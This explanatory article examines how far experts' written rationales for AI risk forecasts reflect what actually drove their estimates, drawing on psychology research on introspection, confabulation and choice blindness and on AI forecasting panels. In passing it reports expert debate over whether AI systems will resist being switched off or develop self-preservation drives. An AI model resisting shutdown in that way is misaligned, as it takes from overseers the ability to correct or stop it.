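# How far experts' stated reasons for their AI risk estimates can be trusted

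## What are experts asked for when they give reasons for an AI risk estimate?

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probability estimates, and often reasons, from people who know a subject. Researchers use it when they lack data, and they have used it heavily to estimate how soon artificial intelligence might do most human work and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Experts usually give their reasons in a rationale, a few written or spoken sentences explaining an estimate. Readers tend to assume the rationale describes what produced the estimate. Psychologists have argued for about half a century over how well people can give such accounts, and the answer matters more than usual for AI risk because there is so little else to check the estimates against.

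In an invented case, a computer security researcher named Ruth sits on a panel of AI experts. The organisers ask her for the probability that AI will cause the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population by 2100, and she enters 8%. In the box underneath, she writes that companies release new models every few months while governments need years to pass a law, so dangerous systems will arrive before anyone has rules for them. Even if Ruth is honest, a reader could be wrong to conclude that slow regulation is why she gave 8%, or that faster regulation would lower her estimate.

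### Drivers, justifications and cruxes

Suppose two colleagues whose judgment Ruth respects had told her over lunch that their own estimates were about 10%. She thought that was a little high, and 8% felt right. The conversation is a driver of her estimate, meaning something that actually influenced it. She had mostly forgotten the conversation by the time she filled in the survey.

She has read and believes the point about slow regulation, and it does support a number well above zero. That makes it a justification, a consideration that supports an estimate whether or not it helped produce that estimate. She would have entered 8% even if she had never come across it.

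Now suppose she learned that AI systems had spent ten years failing at every long project in the physical world, such as running a factory without human staff. Her estimate would drop to 1%. She had never thought about this possibility, so it played no part in her 8% estimate and isn't in her rationale. Whether it will happen is still a crux, a question whose answer would change her estimate substantially.

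The regulation argument is a justification, which a stranger can judge without knowing anything about Ruth. The lunch is a driver, a fact about her past, and the factory question is a crux because it concerns how she would react to news. If she had built a small model, put in her assumptions and reported the result, the uncertain assumptions would be drivers, justifications and cruxes all at once. Often, though, the three differ for ordinary reasons. For example, the speed of AI progress over the past few years may have raised her estimate a lot, but it can't be a crux because she already knows about it.

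*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, uses "crux" for an empirical question on which forecasts of AI's arrival depend, such as whether larger versions of current systems will be enough. The report, which language models largely drafted under the researchers' direction, takes its cruxes from published arguments. Researchers can also look for cruxes by asking people for conditional forecasts, meaning the probability they would give an outcome if something else happened. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, so the pace of progress looks like a crux for many of the experts.

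Readers want different things from a rationale. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that forecasts come without the model of the world that should support them. Even a published list of cruxes, the best effort the writer had seen, didn't help the writer improve their own model. The writer is asking for justifications. Someone deciding how much to trust Ruth's 8% needs her drivers, while a funder choosing what to research next would find her cruxes more useful.

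Organisers often want to know what led experts to their estimates, but reward them for how well they justify those estimates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a standing panel, LEAP, whose organisers use written rationales "to understand the underlying reasons for forecaster responses". The organisers also give prizes for the best rationales, which human and AI judges pick by criteria kept secret to prevent gaming. Whatever the criteria are, a judge who sees only the text can recognise a good argument but cannot tell whether it influenced the writer's estimate.

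### The counterfactual test

By definition, a consideration was a driver if the estimate would have been different without it, with everything else about the person and the situation unchanged. Ruth's lunch was a driver because without it she would have entered 3% instead of 8%. The regulation argument was not a driver, since she would have entered 8% anyway.

This test is awkward to apply because nobody can observe what Ruth would have said without the lunch, and if someone asks her, her answer is just another self-report. The test also fails when there is a backup cause. If another friend would have given her the same figure at dinner, removing the lunch changes nothing, even though the lunch caused her estimate. A yes-or-no answer is also too coarse, since anything that shifted her from 8% to 7.9% would count as a driver. It makes more sense to ask how far the estimate would have moved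 and to specify the alternative, because never having met an argument is different from having met it and rejected it.

Researchers can't put the same question to the same person afresh under different conditions, so they compare groups. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 about, among other things, when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked a random half to name the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They gave the other half fixed years and asked for the probabilities. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Because the formats were assigned at random, the gap is evidence that format strongly affected the answers, at least on average. Researchers can't tell from this comparison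 which individuals' answers it changed.

Researchers can apply the same procedure to an argument. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) had 111 AI experts rate nine statements about AI, read a passage, and then rate the same statements again. Each expert read one of four passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings about powerful technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news story.

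Forecasters occasionally name an influence on their estimate that would be a rather weak justification for it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he gave a 40% chance that by 2030 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. He says the biggest factor was how seriously to take a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one. The panel's median was about 20%, and Mayland points out that forecasters who never saw the remark would approach the question very differently. In effect, he is applying the counterfactual test to other forecasters. His candour makes his account more believable than most, but it is still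 a self-report. Showing the remark to a random half of a panel would give better evidence of how much it moves forecasters in general.

### How an honest report can go wrong

As a record of drivers, a sincere rationale can fail in several ways:

- The expert leaves a driver out. Ruth doesn't mention the lunch, either because she has forgotten it or because a lunch doesn't strike her as the kind of thing one puts in the box.
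- The expert names something that had no effect, as Ruth does with regulation.
- The expert names the right considerations and misjudges their weights. She might say that the speed of progress counted most and the difficulty of controlling AI counted a little, when across her actual forecasts it is the other way round.
- The expert settles on a number first and composes the reason afterwards, because the box needs filling.

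Ruth could come up with her reason late and still be right about what influenced her. But she would be working it out roughly as an onlooker would, by guessing from what usually causes such things, and an onlooker would probably guess the regulation argument too.

Expert rationales on LEAP average 92 words, by Murphy and colleagues' count, which is too short to list everything behind a forecast for the year 2100. An expert who leaves out a consideration may know about it and have judged it too minor or too obvious to include.

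Experts may also be insincere, knowing what moved them but writing something else. Admitting that she copied a friend would hurt an expert's reputation, and her employer might object if she described what she has seen at work. Or she may hope that officials will read the results, and so pick the argument most likely to sway them. Some experts handle the conflict openly, and several LEAP members skip questions on which they have inside information. Sarma and colleagues raise a related worry about prediction markets, where people with a stake in AI companies could move prices to shape the public story.

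Organisers have decent tools for discouraging insincere estimates. LEAP, for example, uses proper scoring rules, formulas that give a forecaster the best expected score when she reports what she really believes. No comparable tool exists for rationales, because the outcome will show whether Ruth's forecast was any good, but no later event will show what led her to it. Anonymity might make her franker about the lunch if she remembers it, but it wouldn't help when an expert is sincerely mistaken about her reasons.

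### Where researchers collect reasons

Large surveys collect many numbers and few reasons. Grace and colleagues asked mostly for ratings, probabilities and years, with only a few write-in answers. Respondents spend about 15 minutes on the survey, according to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the group that runs the series. Surveys that cover reasons or priorities tend to supply the options, as Field did with the nine statements. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a larger study, in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. It used the Delphi format, in which participants normally see a summary of the group's answers before they answer again.

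Forecasting tournaments also use scores and prizes. Many of the entrants are superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions. Murphy and colleagues use the word only for people who finished in the top 2% in a year of a geopolitical tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, or who did very well on the public site Good Judgment Open. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters and experts first forecast alone and then argued in teams for months, and each team wrote a joint rationale. These rationales summarize the team's discussion and may not describe how any single member arrived at a number.

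Standing panels survey the same people repeatedly. LEAP sends 339 experts five or six questions roughly every month and asks for a written rationale with each. The median expert spends at least 44 minutes on a survey, or seven to nine minutes per question to read it, choose figures for several dates and explain them. Superforecasters on the panel take about twice as long and write more.

Structured debates are much smaller than surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one from 2023 in which 22 people who disagreed sharply about the danger worked together to find out why. In a debate, an opponent can question a reason on the spot, which doesn't happen with a written survey answer.

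### Why AI risk is a hard case

Someone who forecasts rain every day also learns every day whether it rained. If she relies too heavily on one sign, her errors will eventually reveal it. A researcher with a few hundred of her forecasts can also estimate which signs she relies on and compare that with what she says. There is no similar series of forecasts and outcomes for human extinction, because it happens at most once and most experts estimate its probability only a handful of times in their lives.

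Forecasters get feedback only on nearer events. The Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 of the tournament's short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall, and that both had underestimated AI progress. A forecaster can learn from this that she misjudged the pace of progress. She learns much less about whether her reasons for putting catastrophe at 1% or 10% were good, and even less about whether those reasons actually led her to that estimate. Expertise in AI doesn't make up for the limited feedback. Grace and colleagues say their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting it.

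Experts also disagree about what they are forecasting. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of artificial general intelligence, from doing most economically valuable work to automating AI research itself. In the 2023 survey, the even-odds date was 2047 for machines that beat people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation, although the two sound like nearly the same event. Mayland warns that with a loosely worded question "you might get 100 people forecasting 100 different questions". Organisers can also misdescribe a question. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average LEAP expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the experts had predicted what share of the panel would describe the world that way, and the Institute changed the wording after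 readers objected. A reader who mistakes the question will also misread the experts' reasons, because they explain the answer to a different question.

Anyone who works in AI has also heard the public argument many times, with some people saying that machines will resist being switched off and others calling this science fiction. People can give an estimate without having thought much about these arguments. AI Impacts reports that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5% for human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, the same as the whole sample.

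Field drew the survey's nine statements from transcripts of 42 earlier interviews in which AI researchers responded to the standard case for existential risk. Field used a language model to extract their main objections and turned the top nine into survey items. The answers formed two clusters. People who expected AI to remain a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that the risks were overstated and that a misbehaving system could be switched off, while others expected drives toward self-preservation to emerge and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, so the clusters may look different among experts as a whole. Field wanted to learn why experts disagree, but these correlations can't show whether a belief made someone worried, whether she adopted it because she was already worried, or whether she picked it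 up from colleagues along with the rest of the cluster.

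## What did experiments on introspection and confabulation find?

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people explain their own judgments by making educated guesses, even if the explanations feel like memories. If they are right, an expert who says what made her worry about AI is making such a guess. Psychologists and philosophers still debate the paper, and many of today's doubts about stated reasons go back to it.

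Nisbett and Wilson separated the results of thinking from the process that produces them. They accepted that people know a lot about their own minds, including what they are paying attention to, what they feel and what they have concluded. But they doubted that people can observe how they reached a conclusion. A woman asked for her mother's maiden name can recall it at once, but she can't say how she retrieved it. Judgments and choices seem different because people usually have an answer when asked how they reached them.

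According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain their own reactions using theories about what plausibly causes what, which they largely pick up from their culture. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that nobody he strongly disliked had come. These theories are often right, so the explanations are often right too. Nisbett and Wilson expected accurate reports when the real cause was easy to notice and seemed a plausible cause of the effect. If a stranger punches a woman, she will know why she dislikes him. But anyone who saw the punch will also know, so her being right is no evidence of introspection, meaning first-person access to her own mental processes rather than inference about them. A confabulation is a sincere explanation with no real grounding in what happened.

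### The evidence from 1977

In the best-known experiment, Nisbett and Wilson pretended to run a consumer survey in a shop. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when giving reasons. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no, and most seemed puzzled or worried by the question.

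In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named the first detergent that came to mind. Across eight such tests, learning the relevant pair raised the frequency of the target answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

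People also said they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. In one experiment, students read a harrowing extract from a John Updike novel. Some copies included a description of a baby's messy crib, and 86% of the students who read it said it had added to the emotional impact. Students whose copies left out the description found the extract just as moving.

In one unpublished study, sixty students gave numerical estimates of how the average student would behave in three experiments. Some of them first learned how one randomly chosen participant had behaved. This information strongly influenced the estimates for some experiments and had no effect on others, but the students reported relying on it moderately every time.

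Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman, who recorded high school students' opinions on busing children to integrate schools and later put the students in discussion groups where a planted classmate argued against the majority. Most of the students who had favoured busing switched sides. The researchers then asked them to recall their original opinions and warned them that they would check the answers. On average, these students remembered having opposed busing all along, and none of them said the discussion had changed their mind. Similarly, an AI researcher whose colleagues have gradually become more worried could come to share their worry without noticing the change, and give sincere reasons for a view she believes she has always held.

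Wilson and Nisbett (1978), in *The Accuracy of Verbal Reports About the Effects of Stimuli on Evaluations and Behavior*, reported four of their experiments and concluded that people's accounts of what influenced them may have little value as a guide to what really did.

### Participants against onlookers

Mistakes like these don't show where people get their answers, so Nisbett and a colleague, Nancy Bellows, tested that by comparing participants with outsiders. The participants were women who read a long file about someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers independently varied five details: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, gave her superb academic credentials, had her spill coffee over the interviewer's desk or mentioned a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her afterwards. The participants rated how much they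 liked her and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible they thought she was. Then they said how much each detail had influenced each rating.

A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, answered questions such as how much they would like someone if they knew she was attractive. Nisbett and Bellows worked out each detail's real average effect by comparing the ratings of readers who saw it with those of readers who didn't. They then correlated the readers' reports with the real effects and with the observers' guesses. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

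| Rating | Readers' reports and real effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were right about what had shaped their ratings of intelligence, presumably because everyone knows that academic credentials are supposed to count. The observers were also right, with a correlation of 0.98. Both groups did badly on the other three ratings and made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that readers and observers had relied on the same theories. They proposed that psychologists credit people with awareness of their reasons only when their reports are more accurate than those of an outsider given a general description of the situation. By that standard, Ruth's remark about slow regulation is not evidence that she is aware of her reasons,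 since an outsider could have guessed it.

### Explaining a choice one didn't make

Comparisons between groups can't show that any particular person was wrong about the reasons for their choice. If position had made no difference, about a quarter of the shoppers would have picked the stockings on the far right, so some of the people who denied its influence were probably correct. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to detect such errors in individuals.

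An experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter had hidden a copy of each photograph behind the other. He laid the cards face down and slid the copy of the rejected photograph across the table, covering the chosen one with his sleeve. When the participant picked up the card, he asked why they had chosen that woman.

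Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs, and the experimenter made the swap on three of them. The researchers excluded two people who saw through the trick because it was performed badly, which left 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 (13%) at the time. Adding swaps that people identified in interviews afterwards, including doubtful cases, raised the total to no more than 26%. People missed swaps between faces that looked quite different about as often as swaps between similar ones. They noticed somewhat more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose. The researchers later described the trick, as a hypothetical experiment, to those who had noticed nothing, and 84% of them said they would have spotted it. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

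Some explanations mentioned features that only the swapped-in woman had, so they couldn't have been accounts of the original choice. For example, someone who had picked a blonde might say he liked her dark hair. Other explanations still reflected the original choice, such as when a participant who was shown a solemn face said he had picked her because she smiled. Many were too vague to assign to either woman because they mentioned features both had, such as a nose. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as the ones people gave for their real choices.

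*How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (2006) describes a second experiment, in which 80 people noticed 27.5% of the swaps. The researchers compared 163 explanations of swapped choices with 228 explanations of real ones, using word counts and a statistical analysis of meaning, and found very few differences. One person who was handed the wrong photograph said they had chosen it for the woman's eyes, and that she had a nice, shapely mouth too.

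For anyone who reads experts' rationales, the similarity between explanations of real and swapped choices matters more than the number of missed swaps, because it suggests that confidence and detail are poor signs that a reason is genuine. It doesn't show that the explanations of real choices were also confabulated. Johansson and colleagues mention that possibility as a radical reading of their results, but they couldn't check whether a person who got the right photograph and said they chose the woman for her eyes was telling the truth.

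The participants were also making quick choices between strangers' faces, with nothing at stake and no reason to expect a trick. Johansson and colleagues say they have no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps if they had been asked to look for them. Other researchers have since tested weightier choices, including investments and pensions in McLaughlin and Somerville's *Choice blindness in financial decision making* (2013). An expert who has published her probability of catastrophe and defended it for years would presumably notice if someone handed her a different number, but one who made up a figure for a survey last spring might not.

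### The case against Nisbett and Wilson

Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper stated its thesis in a way that nothing could refute. Nisbett and Wilson could take a wrong report as evidence that a person lacks access to her own thinking and attribute a correct one to a good theory. Smith and Miller also objected that Nisbett and Wilson defined causes in a way that put them out of participants' reach. In the job applicant study, for example, the "real effect" of the spilled coffee is a difference between the average ratings of two groups, but each participant read only one version of the file and knew only her own ratings.

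Smith and Miller also said that Nisbett and Bellows had used the wrong statistical tests, and their own analysis of the same data found clear evidence that the readers had access to their mental processes. Even without that reanalysis, there is reason to be wary of the original correlations, because each rests on just five pairs of averages, one for each detail in the file. A correlation of 0.14 from five pairs is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.85 and 0.9. Averaging can also obscure accurate reports by individuals. If the coffee made one reader like the applicant more and another like the applicant less, and both said so, the effects and the reports would each cancel out, and the averages would not show that both readers were right.

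Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that the results could come from demand characteristics, which are hints in an experiment that let participants guess what the researcher expects. They also thought that comparing participants with observers was a confounded test. Participants and observers can arrive at the same answer in different ways. A reader may remember being impressed by the applicant's credentials, while an observer only guesses that the reader would be.

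Peter White tried to refute Nisbett and Wilson more directly in 1980, arguing that people report their reasons more accurately when they remember the events of the mental process, which shouldn't happen if they are only applying general theories. *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987), by Sprangers and colleagues, reanalysed White's data and found no evidence for his hypothesis. An improved version of the experiment with 51 undergraduates found none either. This removes one objection to Nisbett and Wilson but does little to prove them right, since a study of that size could easily miss a modest benefit from memory. By 1987 White himself called the original proposal "at present untestable", in a passage that Johansson and colleagues quote, because nobody could say how much introspective access, "whatever that is", goes into a report.

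The most thorough criticism came much later, in Newell and Shanks's *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014). They reviewed several areas of research in which psychologists had claimed that people don't know what drives their decisions. They said a fair test should ask about something relevant to the decision, ask as soon as possible, provide the same cues people had when deciding, and give them no motive to distort their answers. In their view, many famous studies fail at least one of these conditions.

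Newell and Shanks argue that the stocking study fails on relevance, a point they credit to Smith and Miller. Shoppers tend to inspect the items from left to right. If a shopper compares each pair with the one before and prefers the newer pair as long as it seems no worse, she will end up with the last pair, because the stockings are identical. She is right to say that she judged quality, and position matters only because it sets the order in which she looks. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the one she saw on Thursday. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice.

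This is a good defence of the shoppers' introspection, but it is less convincing as a defence of their answers as a list of what drove their choices, because position passes the counterfactual test. If the researchers had put a favourite pair on the far left instead, many of the people who chose it would have chosen another. Similarly, Ruth could truthfully report that 8% reflects how dangerous AI seems to her, without realising that her colleagues shaped that impression over lunch. Her report would then omit what someone needs to know to judge whether her estimate is independent of theirs.

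*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, offers a related defence of introspection. It argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding, which people can introspect on, with the psychological causes of that process, which are not a proper target of introspection. It also argues that sceptics mistake reasoning and remembering for introspection, and then blame introspection for the errors. The article may well be right that introspection is not to blame. But readers of an expert survey want to know the causes, and experts have to reason and remember to supply them, so the errors matter whichever faculty produces them.

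Newell and Shanks concluded that the research on decisions they reviewed contains little convincing evidence of unconscious influence. They also pointed to later studies in which people explained or predicted their own responses better than observers could, contrary to Nisbett and Wilson's claim. Sher and Winkielman (2014) replied that the review understated the evidence for unconscious influences. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agreed that nobody had established a role for an "intelligent" unconscious, but worried that unwary readers would conclude that there are no unconscious influences at all.

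### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

The accuracy of a report also depends on when someone gives it and what the researcher asks for. In the 1980s, the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon distinguished voicing thoughts during a task from explaining them. A person who thinks aloud while doing a sum says whatever is in her short-term memory, such as "seven and five is twelve, carry the one". If the researcher asks her to explain herself, she starts to theorise. If he waits until she has finished, she may have forgotten some steps and fill the gaps with whatever makes sense. Ericsson and Simon therefore distrusted explanations and reports after the fact. They expected that thinking aloud would usually slow people down without changing their thinking, at least if the thoughts were already in words and the task didn't overload their memory. It would still miss steps that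 had become automatic.

Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) tested this in *The validity of verbal protocols*. They gave 24 students four kinds of problem: adding three-digit numbers in their heads, solving anagrams, completing visual patterns and choosing between gambles, such as a 32% chance of $6.90 and a 54% chance of $4.30. The students worked on one kind of problem in silence and on another while thinking aloud. For the other two kinds, they worked in silence and reported their thoughts immediately after each problem.

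The reports students gave afterwards showed clear signs of forgetting. Students who could see only their answer made 25% fewer statements about the addition problems and 74% fewer about the visual patterns than students who were thinking aloud. They also left out 82% of the early steps but only 30% of the final ones. So people may remember the end of their reasoning much better than the beginning.

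Showing the students the original problem again led to a different error. They made 13.3 statements per addition problem, compared with 10.1 from the students who thought aloud. Russo and colleagues suspected that the students were reconstructing steps rather than remembering them, which is easy to do with a sum in front of you. The researchers couldn't be certain, because the students who thought aloud may have left things out, so there was no perfect record to compare against.

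These students spent well under a minute on each problem on average, and began their reports as soon as they finished. An AI expert filling in a rationale box may be trying to explain a view she formed over ten years. She also has the question in front of her and knows the familiar arguments, so she could use them to reconstruct reasoning that leads to her answer.

Thinking aloud also affected accuracy. It lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points on the addition problems, which strain memory, and raised it by 20 points on the gambles, where Ericsson and Simon's theory predicted no change. Perhaps students took fewer shortcuts when they knew somebody was listening. If experts thought aloud while forecasting, their reasons would be fresher, but their forecasts might differ from the ones they would have made in silence.

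### How often does it happen?

Confabulation certainly happens. Some of the people in the photograph experiments explained their choice by pointing to features of a woman they hadn't chosen, and the reinterpretations of the stocking study don't affect that finding. But we can't infer from these experiments how often experts confabulate when they explain an estimate.

Nisbett and Wilson said they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong about their reasons, although they added that their own predictions of what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Their experiments therefore show that people can misreport their reasons, but are a poor guide to how often they do so in ordinary life. The choice blindness figures don't measure this either, because they count how often people notice a swap. If people miss three swaps in four, it doesn't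 follow that three in four of their everyday reasons are false. To estimate how often people are wrong, researchers would need to take a fair sample of ordinary judgments and compare people's stated reasons with what actually influenced them. Adam Morris and colleagues came closer to this in a 2025 study of how people weigh the features of the options they choose between.

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report their reasons least accurately when a long time had passed since the judgment, when the influence seemed too trivial to matter, such as the order in which they saw things, and when they were reacting to the fact that something hadn't happened. They expected more accurate reports where a profession teaches explicit rules for making a judgment and tells its members whether they are following them, as with mechanics diagnosing an engine. AI researchers have no agreed rules for estimating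 the chance of a catastrophe and nobody to correct them, so on this theory their reasons should be among the less reliable ones. But the theory is disputed, and Nisbett and Wilson never tested this prediction on anyone making a forecast of this kind.

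## How well can people report the weight they gave each consideration?

Many of the 1970s experiments tested whether people could name an influence at all. An expert filling in a rationale box can usually think of several considerations, but saying how much each one counted is harder. To study this, psychologists have a person judge many cases that differ in known ways. They then use a statistical model to estimate from those judgments how much each feature counted. These estimates are the person's fitted weights. They also ask the person how much each feature counted, and the answers are her stated weights. Psychologists measure her self-insight by how closely the two sets match.

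Suppose Ruth reads eight short scenarios about the rest of the century and gives a probability of catastrophe for each. The scenarios cover every combination of fast or slow AI progress, good or poor methods of controlling AI systems, and strict or weak regulation. She gives 2% to the scenario with slow progress, good control methods and strict regulation. Fast progress always adds six percentage points to her estimate, poor control methods add three and weak regulation adds one, so the worst scenario gets 12%. The three effects add up to ten points, so her fitted weights are 60%, 30% and 10%. Afterwards she says regulation accounted for half her judgment.

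| Consideration | Fitted weight | What Ruth says | A more accurate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| Control methods | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Regulation | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Correlation with fitted weights | | −0.56 | 0.997 |

Researchers usually score the match with a correlation. Ruth's is negative because she gives the most weight to the consideration that counted least. The more accurate answer scores almost exactly 1, although two of its figures are ten points out, because understating all the differences doesn't lower a correlation. Some researchers therefore also report the average gap between the weights, which is 27 points for Ruth's answer and 7 for the better one. Three considerations are too few for a serious test, since someone who ranked them at random would get the order right one time in six.

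Fitted weights also depend on which cases the expert judges. If the scenarios had included only fast and slightly faster progress, speed would have changed Ruth's estimates less, and its fitted weight would have been smaller even though her views were the same. When an expert says that one consideration counted twice as much as another, it helps to know what range of possibilities she had in mind.

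### A hundred choices between homes

Real people are less consistent than Ruth, so researchers need more cases. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, 2025) asked Americans to make 100 choices, each between two options with nine attributes set out in a table. In two studies the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third they were real films, with ratings for attributes such as plot and dialogue, and participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had picked. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't say they would be asked about it later. After exclusions, each study had between 235 and 251 participants.

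A thorough chooser would work out a total value for each home and take the one with the higher total:

value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Each x is the home's score on one attribute, and each w is the weight the person puts on that attribute. Many people simplify this, and may look at a single attribute or weight every attribute they care about equally. They may also consider only which home is better on each attribute, ignoring by how much. Three ways of weighting and two ways of comparing make six possible methods. For each participant, Morris and colleagues estimated how likely each method was and which weights best explained the choices, allowing for occasional slips. When they tested the procedure on simulated choosers, it identified the right method for more than 80% of them and recovered their weights almost perfectly.

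Participants then rated how much they had cared about each attribute and said whether they had used each shortcut. The researchers correlated each person's nine stated weights with the nine fitted ones. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two home studies and 0.57 in the film study.

These figures are high, but about half the people in the home studies had chosen by a single attribute, so they could score close to 1 just by naming it. Without these people, the averages were 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. Participants might also have scored well mainly by knowing which attributes they had ignored. For just the three attributes that each person had weighted most heavily, the averages were 0.71 and 0.80 for homes and 0.42 for films. So people choosing homes had a good idea of how their main considerations compared, while people choosing films had a rougher idea.

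Participants found it harder to say how they had combined the attributes. Only 35% and 36% reported the whole method correctly in the home studies and 47% in the film study, compared with the one in six expected from guessing. Some of the apparent errors may be the model's, since it also misidentified the method of some simulated choosers. Still, an expert could be right about which arguments mattered to her but wrong about whether she had weighed them or just counted how many pointed towards danger.

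Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results of the home studies, and the scientists greatly underestimated how well participants would report their weights. Their average guess for the correlation between stated and fitted weights was 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80, the highest prediction. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, with an average guess of 0.32. However, the decision scientists' prediction that 36% of participants would report their method correctly was almost exactly right.

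Individual accuracy varied widely around the averages, from almost perfect to worse than chance. Differences in how people chose, how well the model fitted them and how well they understood the questions explained at most about a quarter of this variation. The researchers also measured reasoning ability, attention, experience with the kind of choice and how insightful people considered themselves, but none of these reliably predicted accuracy. Some of the variation may be noise, since nine attributes give only a rough correlation for any one person. If the variation is real, survey organisers have no obvious way to identify the experts whose self-reports deserve more trust, and asking experts how self-aware they are probably won't help.

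### Choosers and paid observers

A participant might know her weights without introspection. If she notices that she keeps choosing the bigger home, she can infer that size matters to her, as could anyone watching. Morris and colleagues therefore recruited new participants as observers. Each observer saw all 100 choices that one earlier participant had made, along with the options, and had to click on the chosen option each time. The observers then answered the same questions about that person's weights and method. Their pay depended on their accuracy, unlike the choosers' pay.

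The observers did worse. For homes, their average correlation with the fitted weights was about 0.63, compared with 0.80 for the choosers. For films it was about 0.32, compared with 0.57. The choosers were also more likely to report the whole method correctly, though this advantage was smaller and the evidence for it weaker.

This was a tougher test than Nisbett and Wilson's comparison of readers and observers, because these observers had seen every choice. They also knew as much as anyone about what people generally want in a home, but they still couldn't match the choosers. The choosers must have had another source of information, most likely their memory of what they had been thinking. Even so, the observers' score of 0.63 is high for people with no access to the choosers' thoughts, so much of what the choosers reported about homes could have come from inference.

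Morris and colleagues acknowledge other explanations for the choosers' advantage. A chooser might remember looking for a flat last year, or have a theory about herself, such as that she can't stand small homes, and work out her weights from that. If so, people with more experience of renting should have given more accurate reports, but they didn't. Observers of a similar age and background to the chooser should also have been more accurate than other observers, since they would share more of her theories, but they weren't. Observers may also have been less attentive because watching someone else choose is dull, although the researchers tried to prevent this by paying for accuracy.

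A better test would be to change how people choose and see whether their reports change to match. *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* (2023), a preprint describing five experiments with 2,191 people, did this for motives. The researchers compared how much people said they wanted various outcomes with the preferences their choices revealed, and again people knew themselves better than observers did. When the researchers shifted participants' social preferences, the reports shifted accurately too. That would be surprising if people were relying on fixed beliefs about themselves, though some may have guessed the intended effect.

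The same experiments found that people whose motives departed from their own standards tended to misreport how much they cared about others. An expert who prides herself on thinking independently might similarly be tempted to play down how much she relied on a colleague.

### Parents choosing schools

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. In one of their four studies, 202 American parents of teenagers made 14 choices, each between three imaginary high schools. The schools differed in seven attributes, including graduation rate, average test score and the rating other parents gave them. The parents then rated the importance of each attribute from 1 to 9 and stated what percentage of their decisions had depended on it.

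The fitted weights had an average correlation of 0.39 with the importance ratings and 0.54 with the stated percentages. The second is the closer measure of self-insight, because a parent can sincerely call five attributes extremely important without saying how she traded them off. Having a child of the right age didn't seem to help. A mixed sample of parents and other adults, who only imagined having a child to place, had a similar correlation, 0.52.

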